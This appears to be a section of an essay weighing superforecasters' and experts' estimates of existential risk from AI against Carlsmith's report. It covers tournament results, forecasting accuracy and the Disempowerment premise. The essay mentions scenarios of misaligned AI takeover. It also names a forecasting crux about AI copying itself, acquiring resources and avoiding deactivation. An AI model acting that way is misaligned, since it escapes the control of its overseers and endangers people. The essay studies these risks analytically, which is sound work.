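### Reasons to doubt them

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that closed within a year, but Carlsmith's premises run to 2070, 47 years after the panel's last update. Even then, if no catastrophe has happened, the result will hardly favour either forecast, because Carlsmith gave it a probability of 95% and the panel 99%.

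Superforecasters also have less evidence to draw on when nothing similar has happened before. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noted that superforecasters and experts in 2022 gave similar answers on global warming and natural pandemics, where there is plenty of data, but different answers on AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

Superforecasters' limited technical knowledge is another concern. The 2022 review gave a 40% chance that expertise matters a great deal in complex fields such as machine learning, and suggested recruiting researchers who enjoy forecasting. But the self-described AI experts on Good Judgment's superforecaster panel gave a lower overall risk than the generalists, so more knowledge of AI would not necessarily have raised the panel's estimate.

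Some critics reject all estimates of existential risk from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay since republished by AI as Normal Technology, argues that no validated method lies behind any of them. Its two writers don't object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Their objection applies equally to Carlsmith's 5% and the panel's 1%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who takes a milder view. She thinks superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more alarmed forecasters, but that the wide spread of predictions shows how clueless everyone is.

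In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, pointed out that people who make policy on these risks already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them, and that stated numbers at least let others see where they disagree. This is a good reason to publish estimates rather than avoid numbers altogether, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate.

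### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith said that the panel had moved him somewhat, but not heavily. He gave three main reasons:

- The written arguments in the superforecasters' reviews had not moved him much.
- He was unsure how far to defer to bare numbers when he did not find the arguments behind them persuasive, especially on long-term questions where the forecasters' record is less proven.
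- He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people rate AI risk lower than he does.

Carlsmith's remark about weighing evidence counts against the first reason he gave. If good forecasters are better at judging how much each consideration matters, their reviews may not show it. A review could make only familiar points and still reach a better estimate than his. He acknowledged this difficulty and thought it especially relevant to a group's combined forecast.

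He also explained that he could not ignore the panel. Higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident that the risk was serious, so lower numbers had to make him less confident. Otherwise, before seeing any results, he could have expected them to make him more worried, which would mean his original estimate was too low.

The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carlsmith's estimate was 10% and that he would have raised it to 13% if the panel had agreed with him or gone higher. If he thought lower numbers were 50% likely, they should take him down to 7%, because the average of 13% and 7% is 10%. If he thought they were 75% likely, they should take him down only to 9%. Carlsmith had not written down a forecast beforehand, but he thought he would have expected lower numbers.

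Financial market prices and academic economists' views seemed to imply a lower probability of AI causing explosive economic growth than his own. Together with the panel's forecasts, this made him somewhat more sceptical of his reasoning.

Carlsmith counted the 2022 tournament as evidence too, because its superforecasters also gave lower estimates than he did "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". A participant who replied to his post denied that most of them had done so, and said there was hardly any arguing, at least in the participant's own group.

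### The 2022 tournament

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered dozens of questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Here are some of the median answers for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
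| An event kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

The organisers counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. The 0.38% and the Good Judgment panel's 1% are therefore estimates of different outcomes. The 0.38% leaves out worlds where people survive under AI rule, but it covers thirty more years.

Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, the organisers rewarded accurate short-range forecasts, persuasive written arguments and correct guesses about what other participants would forecast. This last method, *reciprocal scoring*, tends to pick out people who are accurate on short-range questions, though nobody knows whether that holds over decades. The top fifth of experts by this measure gave much lower estimates than the experts as a whole, in many cases by a factor of ten. That favours the superforecasters only weakly, because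 people with unusual views may be bad at guessing what others think even when their own views are right.

The two sides still disagreed after months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. Superforecasters' forecasts about 2100 can't soon be proved wrong either, so the explanation could apply to them as well.

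Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and that the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He wanted to argue about a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also met no expert with substantial knowledge of machine learning.

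Other participants were harsher. One estimated that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and recalled a member who said extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. Another remembered people giving an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050. But one participant said most of the best discussions came in the later stages. These are a few people's memories of a large event, and they can't show how much effort went into the median answer.

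The organisers also found that estimates of very small probabilities can depend on how the question is asked. Members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when answering in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when answering in odds with different examples to guide them. An institute employee thought the effect was probably smaller for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but the institute had not measured it. Until someone measures it, the difference between 0.38% and 0.1% deserves little weight.

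Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He usually justifies disagreeing with experts by pointing to their bad incentives or weak grasp of statistics, but he thought neither excuse worked here, so he lowered his estimate to 20–25%. He joked that by not deferring completely, he was following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had refused to defer to each other.

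Skilled forecasters also don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a group whose members have strong forecasting records, gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The estimate was 14% among the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining.

### A longer argument in 2023

The 2023 project run by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues addressed much of the criticism about shallow engagement. It brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk, who read background material, argued online and met on video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

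The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI since GPT-4, which they could have learned about without taking part. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, though, so the 0.12% doesn't represent superforecasters in general.

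The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best crux they found was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

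The effect is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but would still be far below the other group's 20%. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would not meet the test by itself, because the test also requires AI to copy itself and avoid deactivation.

Most of the disagreement concerned what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outdo humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, or thought that AI would also need strong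 physical abilities.

The groups also started from different assumptions about history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so a rapid end to humanity was unlikely. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted as a way to forecast anything. Carlsmith's report is such an argument, so it may have had little chance of persuading the sceptics, however good it was.

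Many sceptics still considered their own figures worryingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. People in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues might therefore support some of the same policies even when their probabilities were more than a hundred times apart.

### Checking the forecasts against events

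By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
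|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The scores rose together as AI models improved, so the results are closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. If the results had been independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. The results are a reason to prefer the experts on the pace of AI, though the experts also gave each one less than an even chance.

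Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them less wrong than the experts about climate technology but more wrong about AI.

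Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, which supports treating the median of Good Judgment's panel as better evidence than any one member's number.

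The institute also found no significant link between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk, so good short-range scores don't show whose long-range estimates to trust. The next batch of questions closes in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### What superforecasters expect of AI in 2026

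Superforecasters' expectations of AI have risen faster than experts' since mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute measures how important people expect AI to be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups roughly halved.

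On some measures, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median superforecaster thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. But superforecasters may still be underestimating progress. They forecast that the longest software task AI could complete with that reliability at the end of 2026 would take 3.5 hours, and METR reported a result of just over three hours before the survey closed.

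Most superforecasters are optimistic about AI, even with their higher expectations of it. About 70% expected its effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Someone can expect a positive effect overall and still see a small chance of disaster, so this doesn't show what superforecasters would now say about Carlsmith's premises.

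AI systems have also begun to make such forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock. Its AI forecasters gave less than a 0.5% chance that AI would kill about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. They gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. If "catastrophe" means the death of a tenth of humanity, as in the 2022 tournament, they expect almost as much risk in 24 years as the superforecasters expected in 78.

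The project also covers smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. Harford considers this an advantage because people can observe such losses, which may help them predict larger ones. Seeing the outcomes would give forecasters some of the feedback that questions about 2070 lack, although a good record on accidents would not prove skill at judging a takeover.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But five of Carlsmith's six premises are conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse, and specialists still thought them worse than top superforecasters at these.

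Superforecasters express similar doubts in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Their median forecast was that AI would beat the human score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. But many added that the test favours AI because it includes so many questions about weather, sport and financial data, and that AI does worse on geopolitical questions with little data. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion because it sells human forecasts, but Disempowerment is certainly a question with little data.

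### What the errors imply for Disempowerment

The panel's 5% for Disempowerment assumes that capable misaligned agents exist and have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The error about when AI would pass a mathematics test doesn't directly affect that estimate. It mainly affects Timelines, to which the panel already gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Raising the panel's 80% for Timelines to 100%, with its other estimates unchanged, would increase its overall probability only from 1% to 1.25%.

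The errors could still matter indirectly. A forecaster who expects AI to improve slowly will also expect people to have years to learn from early failures, but faster progress would leave less time. The sceptics' date of 2450 suggests how much this assumption can affect a forecast. Someone who expects humans to remain the main force in the world for four more centuries will give a low chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 almost regardless of how well governments perform.

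Scoring well on tests is also very different from having power over the world, because people will resist an AI that tries to take control. None of the four AI results in the accuracy check measures how well those people would do. Superforecasters' experience with wars, sanctions and elections is more relevant to predicting that than a machine-learning researcher's experience, though every side in those conflicts was human.

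The evidence therefore justifies giving the panel real weight on Disempowerment, but not deferring to it completely. Weighting Carlsmith's 40% and the panel's 5% equally gives 22.5% with an ordinary average and about 16% with a geometric mean of odds. Aschenbrenner's 20% lies between these two averages. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with 20%, and keeping his other five figures, would halve his total to about 2.6%.
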